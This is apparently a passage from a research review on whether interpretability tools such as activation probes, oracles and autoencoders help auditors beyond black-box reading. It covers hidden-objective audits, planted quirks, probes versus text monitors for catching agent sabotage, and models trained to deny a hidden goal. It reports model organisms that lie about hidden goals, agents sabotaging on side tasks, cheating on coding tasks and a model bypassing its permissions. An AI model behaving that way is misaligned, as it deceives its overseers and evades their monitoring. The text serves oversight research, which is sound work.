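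In Anthropic's earlier audit, it is hard to tell what led to the teams' success for a different reason. Four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models score answers during training in place of a human. The three teams with access to both the model and its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface and did not find it.

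The successful teams found the objective through a small set of training documents that described the reward models' supposed biases. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Anthropic later found that a simpler search for texts with similar meanings would have led to the same documents. The contest therefore shows the value of access to the training data, but provides much less evidence about reading activations. It also had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so it could not have measured a modest advantage from one tool.

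### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that ordinary behaviour doesn't. When researchers train a model to keep a word secret, the word shows up in its activations even if the prompt has nothing to do with it, so an auditor can find it by looking for concepts unrelated to the prompt. The everyday behaviour in CHIVE is usually caused by a feature of the prompt, so the relevant concept is expected in the activations and doesn't stand out.

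How much of a trace remains depends on how the model was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted most of the models so that those with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also checked that an investigator could rarely identify the quirk from ordinary samples of the models' output, and excluded one group of models for which it often could.

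Szablewski and colleagues then trained student models on the outputs of the original models, a process called distillation. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the students, although the researchers had aimed to make the behaviour equally strong in both.

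To imitate how a quirk might arise in a real model, they also mixed the relevant examples into one of the original post-training stages instead of adding them afterwards. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret. When the examples were added afterwards, diluting them with an equal amount of unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made two models harder to interpret and two easier, and left four about the same.

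Models with the same behaviour can thus differ in how readable their activations are, so an audit of one group of model organisms is weak evidence of how much a tool will reveal in another. Szablewski and colleagues tested only planted quirks, and only in models with about a billion parameters. Their results fit the idea that planted quirks are unusually easy to find, but don't show that it holds for the models in CHIVE.

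Most of their best results also required a copy of the model from before the training, because the tool used the difference between the two models' activations. Auditors of ordinary models often don't have this earlier copy. Under the theorem, the difference is a separate signal, and it may carry information that the final model's activations alone don't provide.

The tasks also differ. In *AuditBench*, the agent has to discover the hidden behaviour and gets ten guesses, which leaves room for error. The predictor in CHIVE already knows the behaviour and must decide whether one proposed cause is real. A tool that brings up the right topic can therefore help a lot with discovering a behaviour without helping to judge its cause.

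Black-box results also depend on details of the set-up, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a program in which an auditing model stages scenarios for a target model and judge models score the result. They gave the auditing model transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. For one pair of models, the average score for cheating on coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the rise also appeared when the auditor received only a summary of the benchmark. An experimenter who improved the auditor's instructions while adding a white-box tool could easily credit the tool with a rise that came from the instructions.

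### A control with shuffled signals

One way to test whether a tool's output matters is to replace it with output from another case. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, did this with 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote a report on each passage and cited evidence. In some versions, it also received the output of white-box tools applied to another model's activations on the passage. In the control, the output looked the same but came from a different passage, and Qwen was not told this.

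Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. "Surface notes" in the table are relevant sentences that a simple program picked out of the passage. Lower scores are better for misuse of evidence.

| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the text | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box output | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
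| Surface notes and white-box output | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled white-box output | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The report writer cited the shuffled evidence almost as often as the real evidence (9.7 versus 10.1 citations per report). Reviewers scored 39 of the 60 control reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In these reports, the writer had mostly understood the passage but supported its conclusions with evidence about something else. Only three of those reports warned that the evidence was weak.

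Reports written from real output scored 4.60 for correctness, against 3.63 for those written from shuffled output. This gap doesn't show that the real output was informative, because the writer had the passage in both cases and the irrelevant evidence may have made its reports worse. Separating the two effects would require scores for reports written from the passage alone. Yoo generated such reports, but the reviewers didn't score them in full. Adding white-box output to the surface notes raised usefulness from 4.68 to 4.92, but it also made the evidence about seven times as long, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

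The experiment also doesn't concern a model's decisions, since the reports are about what a policy means, which depends on its text. As with BERT and grammar, an ideal reader can't learn more from activations computed from that text than from the text itself, apart from any relevant knowledge stored in the model's weights.

The control would be useful in an experiment like *Pando*. An experimenter could give the predictor relevance scores from a different car model with a similar transcript, which would approximate the scrambled output in the shorter proof of the bound. Any improvement that remained would have to come from something other than the tool's information about the model. For example, the longer prompt might lead the predictor to check its rule more carefully.

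### Probes and text monitors

Developers who want to detect deception or sabotage by AI agents as it happens can use a text monitor (a language model that reads what the agent writes and does) or a probe on the agent's activations. A probe can be accurate and still add little to a monitor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that their probes told deceptive answers from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. But according to Apollo Research, the organisation behind the study, GPT-4o did about as well as the best probe by reading the transcript, even though the researchers had put more work into the probes.

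Newer probes do slightly better than text monitors on some tests. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the speaker had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor, and on another it had 0.980 against 0.976.

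The difference was larger when false alarms were limited to 1%. For the agent Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. Running a probe also takes far less compute than having a large model read everything.

Part of this lead may come from text the monitors didn't see. They read neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The agent's activations can reflect anything it has read, including an instruction to carry out a side task. A developer normally has the reasoning and system prompt and could show them to the monitors.

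The main results also compare probes with monitors, whereas the theorem concerns how much a probe adds to a monitor. Measuring that would require giving a monitor the probe's score along with the text and checking whether its performance improves. Combining two detectors with equal AUROCs could help a lot if they catch different cases, but would be pointless if they catch the same ones.

In another of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but one of them has it. The text of the denial doesn't reveal which one is lying. With the reasoning removed, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If lies and honest denials are equally common, the probe is right 95.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who reads only the denial. By Fano's inequality, the probe must provide at least 0.51 of the 0.693 nats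 needed to determine whether a denial is a lie.

This figure applies to an evaluator who has seen only the denial. Someone who could ask more questions might get the model to act on its goal, which would leave less for the probe to add. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the reply. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over eight model organisms, against 0.908 for the probe. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

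One of the eight models also shows how much a probe's reading can depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers, but not to users of a free version, and to deny this to anyone who asked. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, with a false alarm rate of 2% in both cases. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would learn little from the probe about how it treats business customers.

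### How much a model's own explanation adds

The black-box baseline should include the model's explanations of its answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these explanations help predict the answers of 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Most questions ask the model to classify a person from a short description, for instance as likely or unlikely to have heart disease. The second question in each pair changes one or two details. A predictor sees the model's answer to the first question and predicts its answer to the second, once with the model's explanation and once without.

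The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues also divide each gain by the largest possible gain, which is the share of answers the predictor got wrong without the explanation. On this scale, the explanations removed between 11% and 36.5% of the errors. Even for the best model, more than 60% of the errors remained for other evidence to address.

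Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contradicting that principle.

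They also compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger, and they conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. When both were trained on the same data about one of them, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did.

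The two results may be compatible. The other models in Mayne and colleagues' comparison had to explain a single answer from a model they hadn't been specifically trained on, while those in Karvonen and colleagues' test had learned from about 24,000 examples of the target's behaviour. The apparent self-knowledge could be a model's familiarity with its own typical behaviour, which another model can also acquire from enough examples.

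*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical of self-explanations. It argues that they are unlikely to come from real introspection and that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit them. One reason is that a model's answers and explanations can change from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate, so an evaluator who asks for one may change the decision they are trying to predict.

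For the bound, it doesn't matter whether an explanation comes from introspection. Mayne and colleagues did not add a white-box tool, so their study shows how much the explanation can strengthen the baseline but not how much a tool would then add. In CHIVE, predictors get the tools but not the target's explanation. Leaving out the explanation could have made the tools look more useful than they would be against the full baseline, but the tools showed no benefit even without it.

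### Is prediction the right test?

Researchers can answer the questions in CHIVE without interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues argue that any test of explanations with known answers has this weakness, because the answers must come from some other method. Interpretability tools are most valuable where no other method exists, for instance to find out whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers can't measure a tool's reliability on those questions, so the best available evidence is its performance on similar questions whose answers they can check.

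The questions in CHIVE may not be similar enough to those addressed in the system cards that developers publish with new models. Karvonen and colleagues say that most of the behaviour in CHIVE is fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, and the causes of that behaviour may be represented more clearly in the activations. The claims in system cards also tend to be about what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour.

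Such claims often still imply a prediction. One system card stated that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them when it considered doing so illegitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most of these case studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

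Defenders of the tools often say that researchers can use them to generate hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means. If so, it is unfair to judge a tool by whether it can tell a true hypothesis from a false one. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

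Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without mentioning the cause, and asked each model for five hypotheses, ten times per behaviour. The correct cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least six of the ten attempts for all eight combinations of model and behaviour, and in all ten attempts for six of them. They infer that a strong model can usually list the right explanation without a tool, so the harder problem is identifying which one is right.

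This is a good reply for these four cases, but four is a small number, and Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. An evaluator may also list the right hypothesis but consider it improbable. If a tool then raises its probability from 10% to 60%, the tool has supplied information. Karvonen and colleagues also grant that generating hypotheses is useful for other purposes, such as scanning many transcripts or looking for the quirk of a fine-tuned model. *AuditBench* tests something close to this, and there the tools helped with some models.

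A more basic objection is that the mechanism behind a behaviour can matter even when the behaviour is the same. Suppose one model decides on loans by the applicant's income and another by the applicant's postcode, and the two always agree on the available test cases. A tool that tells the models apart would not improve the predictions, as in the two-field example when the fields always agree. A bank would still want to know which model it had so that it could correct a bad rule.

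The tool would score better on a test that included high earners from poor areas, so the objection is partly about narrow test sets. The objection is harder to answer if two models behave identically on every possible input, because then no question about their present behaviour can distinguish them. They might still respond differently to further training or to changes in their internal components, but testing a claim about such differences requires intervening on the models, which CHIVE cannot allow.
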